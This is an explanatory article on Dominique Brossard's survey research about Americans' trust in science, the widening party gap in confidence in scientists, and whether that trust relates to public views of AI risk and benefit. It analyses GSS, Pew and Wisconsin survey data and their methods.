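# Dominique Brossard on trust in science and who should govern AI

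## Brossard's surveys and what they mean by trust

Dominique Brossard is a professor of life sciences communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She studies how Americans form opinions about contested science, including genetically modified crops, stem cells, nuclear energy and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her evidence comes from surveys, and many of the questions are about trust in scientists and in the companies and public bodies that develop or oversee new technology.

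In a *Q&A* with eCALS, a news site of the university's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, Brossard says she trained as an agronomical engineer in plant biotechnology, worked in management consulting at Accenture for five years, and did a PhD on attitudes toward genetically modified crops. She became chair of her department in 2013 and stepped down in the summer of 2025. Some web pages still list her as chair, but in *A Message from our Chair*, Tracy (2026) signs as interim chair and lists Brossard as a professor. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences elected her a member in spring 2026, UW–Madison News reported.

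Brossard does almost all of this work with collaborators. Dietram Scheufele, also at Wisconsin, directs the Science Communication Incubator Lab (SCI Lab) with her at the Morgridge Institute for Research in Madison. Todd Newman, an associate professor in her department, co-wrote all three survey reports discussed below. In an opinion piece for Civil Beat, a Hawaii news outlet, Brossard herself argues that experts alone cannot handle AI and that the public needs a say in decisions about it. Surveys cannot establish how a society should make decisions, but hers do offer some evidence on whether Americans want that say.

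### Four meanings of trust

A headline that says Americans trust science may rest on any of several questions, and people answer those questions very differently.

The oldest of the survey questions is about how much confidence people have in the scientific community. It has been part of the General Social Survey (GSS) of American adults since 1973, and respondents choose between "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any". Brossard and her co-authors used this series in a 2019 study of long-term polls. The question is deliberately general, so researchers can't tell from an answer whether the respondent was thinking of scientists' skill, their honesty or the usefulness of what they produce.

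Belief that science produces reliable knowledge is narrower, because it concerns a method, not the people who practise it. Brossard's group asks people whether they agree that "Science is the best way that society has for producing reliable knowledge". In the autumn of 2025, 69.1% of respondents agreed at least somewhat, according to *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026).

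Trust to act in the public interest concerns motives, so a person can think scientists are competent and still doubt that they serve the public. Agreement with the statement "Scientists generally act in the best interests of the public" fell to 51.1%, and another 27.8% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

Deference to scientific authority goes furthest, since it grants scientists a right to decide. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports the group's plainest item, from its earlier survey: "Scientists should be able to conduct their research without consulting the public". Only 27.8% agreed, and about 46% disagreed. In 2025, 34.4% agreed with a companion item, "Scientists know best what is good for the public". This item measures deference less cleanly, since respondents might reject it because they doubt scientists' goodwill or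 because they believe that what is good for the public is not a scientific question.

Ruth, an invented respondent, spent thirty years as a hospital laboratory technician. She tells the GSS interviewer that she has a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. Having watched the tests work, she also strongly agrees that science is the best source of reliable knowledge. But she thinks grants and companies steer what scientists choose to study, so she somewhat disagrees that they generally act in the public's interest, and she strongly disagrees that they should work without consulting anyone. These answers are consistent, but a pollster would count her among the most trusting Americans after asking only the GSS question, and among the least deferential after asking only about consulting the public.

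Whether older Americans "trust science less" than younger ones depends a good deal on which survey question is used to measure trust. Mackey and colleagues found that 76.0% of people aged 18 to 25 agreed with the reliable-knowledge item, compared with 64.5% of those 65 and over, a gap of 11.5 points. The gap was about 30 points for "Science should set society's goals," with which 44.3% of the younger group and 13.9% of the older group agreed. The two groups barely differed on whether science and technology will bring more opportunities for the next generation.

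### The cultural authority index

In its 2025 work the group also uses a combined measure, the cultural authority of science. Mackey and colleagues define this as a broad orientation toward science as an institution, made up of trust in science as a way of producing reliable knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and belief that science and technology benefit society. They list seven statements for it, each answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five appeared earlier: reliable knowledge, best interests, knowing best, setting society's goals, and opportunities for the next generation. The other two state that science can answer society's most important questions and that it will eventually answer the important questions of philosophers and theologians. The group then classifies respondents as low, moderate or high on the combined measure.

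An index of this kind can separate people who are broadly warm toward science from people who are broadly cool, but it hides the distinctions drawn in the previous few paragraphs. Mackey and colleagues give no formula, but suppose the index is the average of the answers, scored from 1 to 7. Ruth might give 7 to reliable knowledge and 7 to opportunities, 4 to society's important questions, 3 to the philosophers' questions, 3 to best interests, 2 to knowing best and 2 to setting goals. Her average would be exactly 4. Somebody with no opinions who ticks "neither agree nor disagree" seven times would also average 4. If people high on the index hold a particular view of AI, the index alone cannot show whether that view is associated with their faith in scientific knowledge, their trust in scientists' motives or their deference to scientists.

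The wording of the statements matters too. The group's definition refers to scientists as "appropriate participants" in public decision-making. Agreeing that science should set society's goals goes much further, and many people who want scientists to participate would not agree to that.

### The 2020 and 2025 surveys on AI

Most of the group's evidence on AI comes from two surveys. Both appeared as topline reports, short documents that give percentages with little or no statistical modelling.

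The polling firm YouGov ran the first survey online in February and March 2020, with 2,700 adults and a completion rate of 41.3%. Calice and colleagues say respondents were "matched to a sampling frame" on gender, age, race and education, which means choosing panel members so that the final group resembles the adult population on those traits.

The second comes from Bovitz-Forthright, a market research company and its online panel, which surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two parallel surveys covered human gene editing and human brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow outside the body. Mackey and colleagues pooled the 7,066 respondents from all three surveys, so the 2025 figures on trust given above include everyone in that sample, roughly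 a third of whom had answered the questionnaire about AI.

A trend is hard to identify from the two AI surveys because the method changed between them. Opinion probably shifted too in the five and a half years that separate them. Eom and colleagues report "similar trends" when comparing their results with what they call their 2022 topline report. That report covers the 2020 survey. The group updated the document in April 2022, but the interviews took place more than two years earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

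The introduction that respondents read changed between 2020 and 2025. The 2020 version was a two-sentence definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, without explicit human instructions. The 2025 version added that such machines can learn and can replace humans at many tasks, and it named self-driving cars, face recognition in photo applications, entertainment recommendations, medical research, the military and law enforcement. Respondents who have just read about the military and law enforcement may judge risk differently from those who haven't.

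The wording of the questions also changed. In 2020 the group asked how risky AI would be for "democratic society", and in 2025 for "society". The answer scale is inconsistent within the later report. In the main table for AI, the top two answers are "mostly risky" and "very risky", but in the summary and breakdowns the same respondents chose "very" or "extremely" risky. These labels are not equivalent, and it is unclear which ones respondents saw. In the summary, 84.2% of Republicans see AI as at least somewhat beneficial for society, but the figures in the table add up to 75.6%. Where the text and table disagree, the table is the safer source.

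Differences in response scales cause the most trouble when comparing answers about trust to act in the public interest. In 2020, Calice and colleagues asked how much people trusted each of twelve groups to keep society's best interest in mind while developing AI, on a five-point scale with "somewhat trust" in the middle. For university scientists, 23.2% chose one of the two answers above the middle, or 62.3% if "somewhat trust" is included. The 2025 question asks about scientists in general, does not mention AI, and has a neutral midpoint. Its figure of 51.1% would be a large rise from the first 2020 figure or a moderate drop from the second, but neither comparison is very reliable.

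Agreement rose on the two items that kept the same wording, from 55.1% to 69.1% for science being the best way of producing reliable knowledge and from 22.3% to 34.4% for scientists knowing best. But the survey firm changed, and so did the questionnaire around the items. By contrast, the Morgridge Institute for Research's profile *Dominique Brossard* cites surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, in which the share of Americans who say science has had a mostly positive effect on society fell from 73% in 2019 to 57% in 2023 and had recovered only to 61% by 2026. Pew asked a different question, so both results could be right. Still, a 14-point rise in regard for science over a period when Pew found a net decline looks more like a difference between panels than a change in opinion.

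### Who answered in 2025

Eom and colleagues call their sample "nationally representative". Neither they nor Mackey and colleagues explain how they selected respondents or whether they weighted the answers, which means counting some people's answers more heavily to correct for gaps in the sample.

Forthright describes its panel as a community of members whom it pays to take part in research. Stagnaro and colleagues (2026), in *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, classed it as an opt-in panel with demographic quotas, meaning people volunteer and the firm fills set numbers of places by traits such as age and sex. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, according to the company's description of a 2025 poll on AI. Pew instead draws home addresses at random and invites the people who live there, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection (Pew Research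 Center, 2025).

A rough check of the published numbers suggests that the researchers most likely did not weight the AI survey by education. Mackey and colleagues report that 21.7% of the respondents in their pooled sample had no more than a high school education, compared with more than a third of American adults. In the AI survey, support for federal funding of AI research was 35.2% in that group, 45.6% among people with some college and 54.5% among graduates of four-year colleges. Combining those three figures in the proportions of the raw pooled sample gives 46.6%, almost exactly the 46.5% that Eom and colleagues publish. Weighting the least educated group to its true share of the population would have lowered the total by about two points. This calculation assumes that the AI survey had the same educational mix as the pooled sample.

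The group's own survey provides a better test because it repeated five questions from a November 2024 Pew survey, which allows a direct comparison.

| Answer | Mackey and colleagues, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | Pew, Nov. 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have too little influence in policy debates | 51.5% | 41% |
| Scientists should take an active role in policy debates | 57.2% | 51% |
| Scientists are usually better at policy decisions on scientific issues | 49.2% | 43% |
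| Scientists judge solely on the facts | 55.0% | 50% |
| Public opinion should play an important role in such policy | 49.0% | 48% |

Mackey and colleagues write that their findings "replicate" Pew's. That is fair for the last row, but on the other four their respondents are more favorable to scientists by 5 to 10.5 points. The gap is widest on influence. Almost identical shares said scientists have too much influence (20.2% and 20%), so the extra support came mostly from people who would otherwise have called the amount about right. Pew's columns add up to 98% or 99%, presumably because some people gave no answer, but that explains a point or two at most. Some of the rest may be real change in opinion over ten or eleven months. The simplest explanation for four differences in the same direction is that people who volunteer for this panel think somewhat better of scientists than Americans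 in general do, so the 2025 percentages on trust are probably a few points too high.

Research gives reasons for caution about opt-in panels but doesn't single out Forthright as a bad one. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online surveys from 2021, with nearly 30,000 respondents, against 28 benchmarks from high-quality government data. Pew masked the firms' names, so the finding applies to opt-in samples as a type, not to Forthright specifically. The professional body for American pollsters has advised against any claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels, in guidance that Langer (2026) quoted at its annual conference. Forthright did well in a comparison by Stagnaro and colleagues, who gave the same questionnaire to nine opt-in samples, 13,053 people in all. It was one of the two samples closest to a standard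 national election study on both attitudes and demographics, though it ranked in the middle on attention and effort.

They found that in all nine samples, Republicans resembled the Republicans in the national benchmark less closely than Democrats resembled the Democrats in it. An error of the same size and direction in both parties would cancel out when comparing them, but an error that is larger for one party distorts the estimated gap between them. Brossard's trust surveys attract the most attention for that gap.

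## Confidence in scientists since 1973 and the party gap

Scientists were increasingly worried that their work was becoming a partisan matter, so Krause, Brossard, Scheufele and colleagues (2019), in *The Polls—Trends*, examined several decades of polling. They began after the 2017 March for Science, a protest by people who feared that the Trump administration would discount or suppress scientific information. In 2019, the party gap in confidence in scientists looked modest.

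### The 2019 study

Their main series was the GSS question on the scientific community, which refers to "the people running these institutions" and so strictly measures confidence in the leaders of science. In 2018 about 40% of respondents had a great deal of confidence, and the figure had changed little since 1973, according to Hamilton (2019), in *Americans maintain high levels of trust in science*, the university's account of the study. In Harris polls over two decades, roughly three quarters of Americans likewise said they would trust scientists to tell the truth. Scientists did better than most professions, though doctors and teachers also did well. Confidence held up on contentious subjects such as global warming and nuclear energy, and the German and British public gave broadly similar answers.

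Confidence in scientists depended more on where people lived than on how they voted. Over the previous thirty years, about 30% of rural residents had expressed confidence in scientists, compared with nearly half of suburban residents. Confidence among city dwellers fluctuated more. About 40% of Christians had a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 50% to 60% of people with another religion or none.

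The party gap in 2018 was about half the size of the rural-suburban one. Around half of Democrats and 40% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists, and over 45 years the figure for each party had varied between 35% and 50%. Krause, the lead author, said the new gaps appeared because one group's confidence rose, and that confidence had not fallen sharply in any group the team examined. Brossard concluded more broadly, "There's no war on science among the American public."

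The exact levels differ by source. An Associated Press analysis in *Confidence in science fell in 2022 while political divides persisted, poll shows* (Burakoff, 2023) puts the 2018 figures at 48% overall, 55% for Democrats and 45% for Republicans. Both accounts imply a party gap of about 10 points, so the gap is better supported than the levels.

The paper itself was less reassuring than the publicity. Li and Qian, in *Polarization of public trust in scientists between 1978 and 2018*, quote it as describing a "sharply increased gap" between the parties from 2016 to 2018, when the difference reached 11 points. They also cite the sociologist Gordon Gauchat, who found in 2012 that confidence had been falling among conservatives since the 1970s, at a time when Democrats and Republicans still had similar levels of confidence. Many conservatives were Democrats in the 1970s, so comparing people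 by party could miss a decline that showed up when comparing them by ideology.

### A stable average and a reversal between the parties

Seven years later, in the same journal, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) published *Continuity and change in trust in scientists in the United States*. They accepted that average confidence had been stable and used more than fifty years of data to examine differences between groups. In the 1970s Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, but today Democrats are far more likely to.

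Republicans had more confidence in scientists than Democrats did until about the turn of the century and fell below them around 2008, according to *The Strange New Politics of Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. James Druckman, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, has since argued that science divides the parties more than any other institution, including the Supreme Court, organized religion and the military (Center for Political Studies, *James Druckman presents the Miller-Converse Lecture*, 2026).

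The national figure can stay steady while the parties move apart, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. If two parties are the same size and 40% of each has a great deal of confidence in scientists, the national figure is 40%. If one party then rises to 50% and the other falls to 30%, the national figure is still 40%, but the parties are now 20 points apart.

Burakoff gives the national figure for confidence in scientists as 48% in both 2018 and 2021. Over the same three years, confidence fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 11 among Democrats, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

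Schulman and colleagues attribute the long reversal mostly to changes in who belongs to each party. Women, Black Americans, rural residents, religious people, those without degrees and those on lower incomes have reported less trust in scientists for half a century, and these differences have barely changed. Party allegiance, however, has shifted, mainly by education and religiosity.

A party gap can open without anyone changing their mind about scientists. In an invented example, 50 of 100 graduates and 30 of 100 people without degrees have a great deal of confidence in scientists. If each party draws equally on both groups, the share with a great deal of confidence is 40% in both parties. If people then switch parties until one has all the graduates and the other has everyone else, the shares become 50% and 30%, while the overall share stays at 40%.

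In his lecture, Druckman made the same point with a chart that plotted states by their residents' trust in scientists and their COVID-19 vaccination rates. When he colored the states by their 1976 presidential vote, Democratic and Republican states were scattered across the chart. With the 2016 vote, Democratic states clustered where trust and vaccination were high, and Republican states where both were low.

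### The widening after 2018

Re-sorting happens slowly, but the party gap has grown quickly since 2018. Burakoff reports that in the 2022 GSS, 53% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence. Democrats had fallen two points in four years and Republicans 23, widening the gap from 10 points to 31.

Pew's surveys show more precisely when the break happened. Pew asks how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public", and it counts independents who lean toward a party with that party. The figures below come from *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026), whose latest survey reached 5,111 adults in October 2025.

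| Pew survey | Democrats, at least a fair amount | Republicans, at least a fair amount | Democrats, a great deal | Republicans, a great deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 91% | 82% | 43% | 27% |
| April 2020 | 91% | 85% | 52% | 27% |
| December 2021 | 90% | 63% | 43% | 13% |
| October 2025 | 90% | 65% | 44% | 13% |

On the broader measure, the parties were 6 points apart when the pandemic began and 27 points apart twenty months later. On the stricter measure, the gap had already reached 25 points by April 2020, because Democrats' confidence in scientists had risen while Republicans' had stayed the same. Li and Qian had criticized the 2019 study for tracking only the top answer, and Pew's data support their criticism because the choice of cut-off changes both the size of the gap and when it seems to open.

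Mostly the same people were Republicans in April 2020 and December 2021, so most of that 22-point fall must reflect people changing their answers. Sorting by education also cannot produce a party gap larger than the gap between graduates and non-graduates. In the invented example, both gaps were 20 points. In Pew's 2025 survey, 37% of graduates and 23% of non-graduates had a great deal of confidence, a difference of 14 points. Even if every graduate were a Democrat and everyone else a Republican, that difference could account for less than half of the 31-point party gap.

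Sorting by religion would contribute to the party gap, but the same survey shows that the gap is large even among people with similar schooling. Among graduates, 56% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists. Republicans without a degree were almost the same as those with one, at 13%. Pew found that the old gap between White and Black adults largely closed after the pandemic began, because White Republicans lost confidence.

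Milkoreit and Smith (2024), in *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States*, found a similar result using the GSS and political ideology. After adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and education, they estimated that in 2022 a liberal had a 60% chance of expressing a great deal of confidence, up from 52% in 2016, and a conservative had a 30% chance, down from 37%. They consider the Trump presidency and the pandemic as causes and conclude that existing theories do not fully explain the break. *The Strange New Politics of Science* raises another possibility, that distrust of science now draws people toward the Republican Party. This would also produce a gap between Democratic and Republican graduates, but it would not easily explain such a sudden drop either.

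Surveys differ on whether Democrats' confidence has held steady. Pew finds it almost unchanged since 2019. Harvard's Shorenstein Center reports that "high trust" fell between 2020 and 2025, from 67% to 50% among Democrats and from 54% to 26% among Republicans. Part of the difference may come from the starting year, since Democrats' confidence was also unusually high in Pew's 2020 data. *The widening political divide over science*, a preprint that extends the GSS series to 2024, finds that the decline now includes moderates as well as conservatives, Republicans and regular churchgoers.

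### The Wisconsin figures for 2025

Brossard's group now reports a party gap three times the size of the one in the 2019 study. Mackey and colleagues found that in autumn 2025, 68.3% of Democrats, 42.8% of independents and 35.4% of Republicans agreed at least somewhat that scientists generally act in the best interests of the public. Nearly the same share of Republicans, 35.5%, disagreed.

These numbers do not continue the GSS series, because the Wisconsin item is about motives. Pew's question is much closer in meaning to the Wisconsin item, yet 65% of Republicans gave Pew a favorable answer in the same month.

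The answer scales probably explain most of that difference. Pew offers four levels of confidence and no neutral option. The Wisconsin scale has a midpoint, which 29.1% of Republicans and 23.3% of Democrats chose. Together with those who agreed, they make up 64.5% of Republicans and 91.6% of Democrats, close to Pew's 65% and 90%. People with no firm view of scientists' motives seem to tell Pew that they have "a fair amount" of confidence. Two surveys of the same public could therefore find that two thirds of Republicans trust scientists or that one third do, depending on the answer scale.

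Independents are much closer to Republicans (7.4 points away) than to Democrats (25.5 points). Li and Qian cite a 2013 survey of registered voters that found the same pattern, and the researchers who ran it concluded that Democrats were the unusual group. The exact distances may be off, because volunteer panels tend to represent Republicans less well.

The party gap is also smaller on questions that are not about scientists' motives. It is 32.9 points on the question about the public's best interests, compared with 28.1 points on whether science is the best way to produce reliable knowledge; 54.9% of Republicans agree that it is. The gap is only 11.6 points on whether science and technology will bring more opportunities for the next generation, and 68.4% of Republicans agree that they will.

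### The trust fallacy

In 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were newly available, Krause, Scheufele, Freiling and Brossard published *The Trust Fallacy*, a broader criticism of alarm about public trust, in *American Scientist*. The article opens with Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, telling CNN that about half the country did not trust the vaccine and that nobody would accept an injection they didn't trust.

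A trust fallacy, in their sense, is a mistaken belief about society's lack of trust in science. They argue that such beliefs do damage because officials who misread the public can spend money on the wrong problem and choose the wrong policies, and because talk of a public in revolt can make science more political. They also dispute the assumption that more trust is always better. Science often advances by challenging old ideas, so a democracy needs skepticism alongside trust. They put some of the responsibility on communicators, who can lose an audience by ignoring its values, glossing over uncertainty or promising simple solutions.

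Later evidence supports much of this. Schulman and colleagues found that Democrats believe the party divide over scientists is more than twice its actual size, which is a trust fallacy of the kind the essay describes. Other studies suggest that defending science in public can backfire. Li and Qian cite a panel survey by Motta in which liberals' and conservatives' attitudes toward scientists moved further apart just after the March for Science. Druckman pointed to experiments in which presidential endorsements by scientific magazines lowered Republicans' trust in scientists.

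But the essay appeared at an unfortunate time, in summer 2021, in the middle of the 22-point fall that Pew recorded among Republicans. By then, worry about their trust was justified. Cuomo's concern also had some basis, since Druckman found higher vaccination rates among people and states with more trust in scientists, although a correlation cannot show how many refusals distrust caused. The defense of skepticism is also hard to apply to these surveys. Useful skepticism responds to particular claims and the evidence for them, whereas the GSS and Pew questions measure confidence in scientists in general, which party now predicts very well.

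Of the 2019 findings, the comparison with other institutions has held up best. In October 2025 Americans had about as much confidence in scientists as in the military, and far more than in business leaders or elected officials. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* notes that confidence fell between 2020 and 2023 in all eight groups it asked about, not only in scientists. The rural gap also persists, since Schulman and colleagues find it throughout the half century.

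The claim that average confidence has been stable needs qualifying. Burakoff reports that the share with a great deal of confidence fell from 48% in 2021 to 39% in 2022. This was a real drop, but it left the share near the 40% Hamilton gave as normal. On Pew's measure, the total is still ten points below its April 2020 level.

Brossard also said in 2019 that "Trust in science is about more than politics", and for that year's data she was right. Li and Qian estimated that education and race still predicted confidence in 2018 better than ideology did, though their models predicted individual answers only moderately well. The study's finding of a modest party gap has not lasted, because the gap roughly tripled within four years of the last survey it used.

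Brossard's denial of a "war on science" still holds for most of the public if the phrase means hostility to research itself. In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% of Republicans called government investment in scientific research worthwhile, and Republicans drove a six-point rise in that view since 2023. That support does not always extend to the budget. The Shorenstein Center found that a quarter of Republicans want scientific research funding cut, while 31% want it increased.

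## Does trust in science make people accept experts' views of AI risk?

Democrats are now much more likely than Republicans to trust scientists. This gap could matter for AI, because few people can judge for themselves how dangerous it is. Calice and colleagues found that in 2020 fewer than 15% of Americans considered themselves mostly or very informed about the science behind AI, its uses, its effects on society or its regulation. On average, respondents answered about four of nine factual questions correctly.

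People who can't check a technical claim about risk can judge it by whether they trust the person making it. If they do, those who trust scientists should worry less than others when scientists call a technology safe, and more when scientists warn about it. Brossard and her co-authors have studied trust and support for new technologies for almost twenty years, but they have much less evidence on warnings.

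### Deference and earlier technologies

In 2007, Brossard and Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher then at American University, published a study of opinions about agricultural biotechnology, based on a random survey of 1,500 New York State residents. According to *Survey examines Americans' trust in science* (Chaptman, 2007), a university account of the study, many of them formed their opinions by deferring to scientists, without drawing on news coverage or technical knowledge. Brossard and Nisbet thought people learn this deference from school and popular culture, and that it gives them "an almost natural pro-science or pro-technology view" when a controversy breaks out. Religious and environmental values can work against this view.

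"We trust scientists to the point that we defer to them," Brossard said at the time. That overstates how deferential most Americans are, since only 22.3% in 2020 and 34.4% in 2025 agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public. Mackey and colleagues found that 47.9% of Democrats and 21.8% of Republicans agreed in 2025. Deference can still predict opinions of a technology well if the deferential minority judges it differently from everyone else.

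Brossard was also uneasy about what she had found. She asked "how much trust is too much trust?" and said it isn't necessarily good for citizens to think scientists should have the final say on new technologies, which have ethical, legal and social consequences.

Anderson, Scheufele, Brossard and colleagues (2012) separated deference from trust in *The Role of Media and Deference to Scientific Authority in Cultivating Trust*, which examined where Americans' trust in sources of information about nanotechnology comes from. They treated deference as a lasting outlook, and trust in a particular group of scientists as something that can rise or fall with events. People who deferred more to scientific authority, and those who followed public affairs news more closely, had more trust in both scientists and government agencies. Unlike deference, trust was not significantly related to people's views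 on public participation in science.

Howell, Wirz and colleagues, again including Brossard, tested that difference with nationally representative data in *Deference and decision-making in science and society* (2020). They found that deference predicted what they call anti-democratic views, namely that scientists and not the public should make decisions about science in society. Trust in scientists and belief in science as authoritative knowledge were associated with deference, but both predicted support for public involvement.

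*Science & the Authoritarian* (Howell, 2019), a dissertation that appears to include an earlier version of the same study, describes the method in detail. YouGov surveyed 1,600 adults about human gene editing in December 2016 and January 2017. Howell measured deference by how much people agreed that scientists know best and should do what they think is best even if they have to persuade others. She measured trust in university scientists, industry scientists and medical professionals as sources of information in scientific controversies. She then used regression to estimate how each attitude related to an opinion among people who were similar on the other measures, such as age, education, religiosity and ideology.

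People who deferred to science more, trusted it more or believed in it more saw less risk and more benefit in gene editing. After controlling for demographics, religiosity and ideology, the three attitudes together accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived benefit but only 8% of the variation in perceived risk.

A person one standard deviation higher in deference was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in support for scientists consulting the public before applying gene editing to humans. Belief in science was associated with a similar-sized increase in support, but only when Howell compared people with the same level of deference. Without that adjustment, the correlation was close to zero (0.05). Trust had no significant relation to support for consultation in the dissertation, so the democratic leaning associated with trust in the 2020 paper looks less secure than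 the finding about deference. The full model explained only about 11% of the variation in support for consultation.

Accepting an expert's estimate of a risk is different from letting the expert decide whether to take it. A voter might believe a scientist who puts the chance of an accident at one in a thousand and still want a say in whether that risk is acceptable.

The studies of biotechnology, nanotechnology and gene editing did not test how people respond when scientists warn about a technology in their own field, so they don't show whether trust in science would lead people to accept experts' warnings about AI. A "pro-technology view" is the same as the experts' view only while experts favor the technology. When scientists warn about it, someone who follows scientists should become more worried, but someone who simply likes science and its products may not.

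### Regard for science and views of AI in 2025

More Americans see high risk in AI than see high benefit. When Eom and colleagues asked in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society, 48.6% chose one of the two highest answers, while 25.5% did so for benefit. Fewer people (24.1%) saw that much risk to themselves personally. Although 69.5% expected AI to have harmful unintended consequences, 61.2% supported research involving AI.

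Eom and colleagues also divided respondents by their score on the cultural authority index.

| Share of respondents, October 2025 | Low cultural authority | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support research involving AI | 50.2% | 58.6% | 74.9% |
| Support federal funding for it | 32.0% | 45.2% | 62.2% |
| Support industry funding for it | 42.0% | 49.6% | 64.5% |
| AI mostly or very beneficial for society | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.6% |
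| AI mostly or very risky for society | 52.9% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| AI mostly not or not at all risky for society | 11.3% | 14.4% | 17.5% |

Support and perceived benefit rise from the low group to the moderate one and again to the high one. The share seeing high risk falls by 8.5 points from the low group to the moderate one, then rises by 4. The published totals imply that each group has roughly 840 people. Even in random samples of that size, differences of less than about five points could easily be chance, including the 4-point rise and the 4.5-point difference between the low and high groups. The 18.6-point difference in perceived benefit is far too large to dismiss as chance.

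People with more regard for science see more benefit in AI, but they are not consistently more or less likely to see high risk. In the last row, people with high regard for science seem slightly less worried, though these differences are also small. Howell similarly found that attitudes to science were much more strongly related to the perceived benefits of gene editing than to its perceived risks.

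These percentages can't show that regard for science changes anyone's opinion of AI. They compare different people at one time, and someone impressed by a chatbot might instead come to think better of science. A general enthusiasm for technology could also produce both attitudes. In 2020, people who had used many kinds of device were more excited about new gadgets and nearly twice as likely as others to have high trust in university scientists on AI. Education is a weaker explanation for perceived benefit. In 2025, 27.8% of graduates and 20.8% of people with no more than a high school education saw high benefit, and that 7-point difference is too small to account for the gap of 18.6 points.

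The way the group built the index may also explain part of its link with benefit. One of its seven statements is that science and technology will bring more opportunities for the next generation, and a person who believes that is already likely to expect good things from AI. All seven statements are also positive about science, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement will score high on the index and also agree that they support AI research. The benefit and risk questions partly avoid this problem because they don't ask for agreement.

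Democrats and Republicans differ widely in their trust in scientists but hardly at all in how risky they think AI is. The share who saw high risk to society was 48.7% among Democrats, 49.5% among independents and 47.0% among Republicans. This suggests that trust in scientists doesn't strongly affect how risky AI seems, in either direction, unless some other difference between the parties, such as attitudes toward business or regulation, cancels out the effect almost exactly. The two parties were also close on high benefit, at 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans, with independents lower at 20.0%.

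The parties were fairly close in 2020 too. That year, 28.1% of Democrats and 33.3% of Republicans saw high risk, this time for "democratic society", and Democrats were somewhat more likely to see high benefit (22.7% against 17.9%). By 2025 Democrats were no longer more likely to see high benefit, even though they still had much more regard for science than Republicans did.

Americans aged 18 to 25 have more regard for science than those aged 65 and over on most of the group's questions, but in 2025 they were also more likely to see high risk in AI, by 57.4% to 44.1%. In 2020 the two groups differed by only two points. Age therefore doesn't fit the argument either, if one expects trust to reassure people. Young people might be listening to warnings or worrying about finding work, and the survey doesn't show which.

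### What AI researchers expect

Whether trust brings people closer to experts' views depends on what experts think. The group surveyed almost 2,200 researchers who had published on AI in 2022 and reported two of the results in a 2023 article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Of the researchers, 90.3% predicted that AI applications would have unintended consequences and 75.9% did not think society was prepared for their effects. Two years earlier, 69.0% of the public had expected unintended consequences and about 52% had thought society unprepared.

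The researchers were more worried than the public by over 20 percentage points on both questions, but many members of the public had no view. On unintended consequences, 24.0% neither agreed nor disagreed and only 7.0% disagreed. Among people who took a side, about 91% expected unintended consequences and 72% thought society was unprepared. Both figures are very close to the researchers'. Some researchers may also have chosen a middle answer, so the comparison is inexact. Still, most of the gap seems to come from people who had no opinion, and few Americans rejected the researchers' views.

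"Unintended consequences" is also a weak measure of alarm, since the consequences could be good. In the 2025 survey, 51.7% of respondents expected AI to have valuable unintended outcomes. People can expect unintended consequences and still support the technology. In 2020, graduates were more likely than people with no more than a high school education to expect unintended consequences (81.9% against 57.4%) and to support the use of AI (58.0% against 34.7%).

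Bao's (2022) dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brossard supervised, compared US-based AI researchers with the public more directly. The two groups saw similar levels of risk in AI, but the researchers saw more benefit.

People high on the cultural authority index differ from people low on it in much the same way that researchers differ from the public, seeing more benefit in AI but about the same risk. This is the best evidence in the group's work that trust brings people closer to experts, since people who follow researchers should show this pattern. But general optimism about science would produce the same pattern, even in people who had never heard a researcher's opinion. Neither AI survey reports a question about what respondents believe experts think, so there is no way to choose between the two explanations.

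Researchers could test this by randomly showing some people a warning from AI scientists and others a reassurance, then asking everyone how risky AI is. If the argument is right, people who trust scientists should rate AI as riskier after the warning than after the reassurance, and the difference should be much smaller among people who distrust them. Howell's gene editing survey randomly gave people one of five versions of background information, but she used this only as a control and did not examine whether trust changed the response.

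Evidence from outside the group suggests that trust may matter more for particular fears than for an overall rating of risk. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, surveyed a large number of American adults about specific possible outcomes of advances in AI. General trust in science was among the main variables associated with the direction and strength of their concern, along with gender, experience of using a large language model such as ChatGPT, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. The link with trust is again a correlation and does not show that people were following scientists' advice.

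The finding on experience also weakens the argument's starting point. People who have caught a chatbot making a mistake don't need an expert to tell them that it makes mistakes. By October 2025, 53.3% of Americans said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74.4% knew that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Many people can now judge at least some of the risk of these everyday failures themselves. Trust in experts should matter most for disasters that haven't happened, because people can't judge that risk themselves.

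### Warnings of catastrophe

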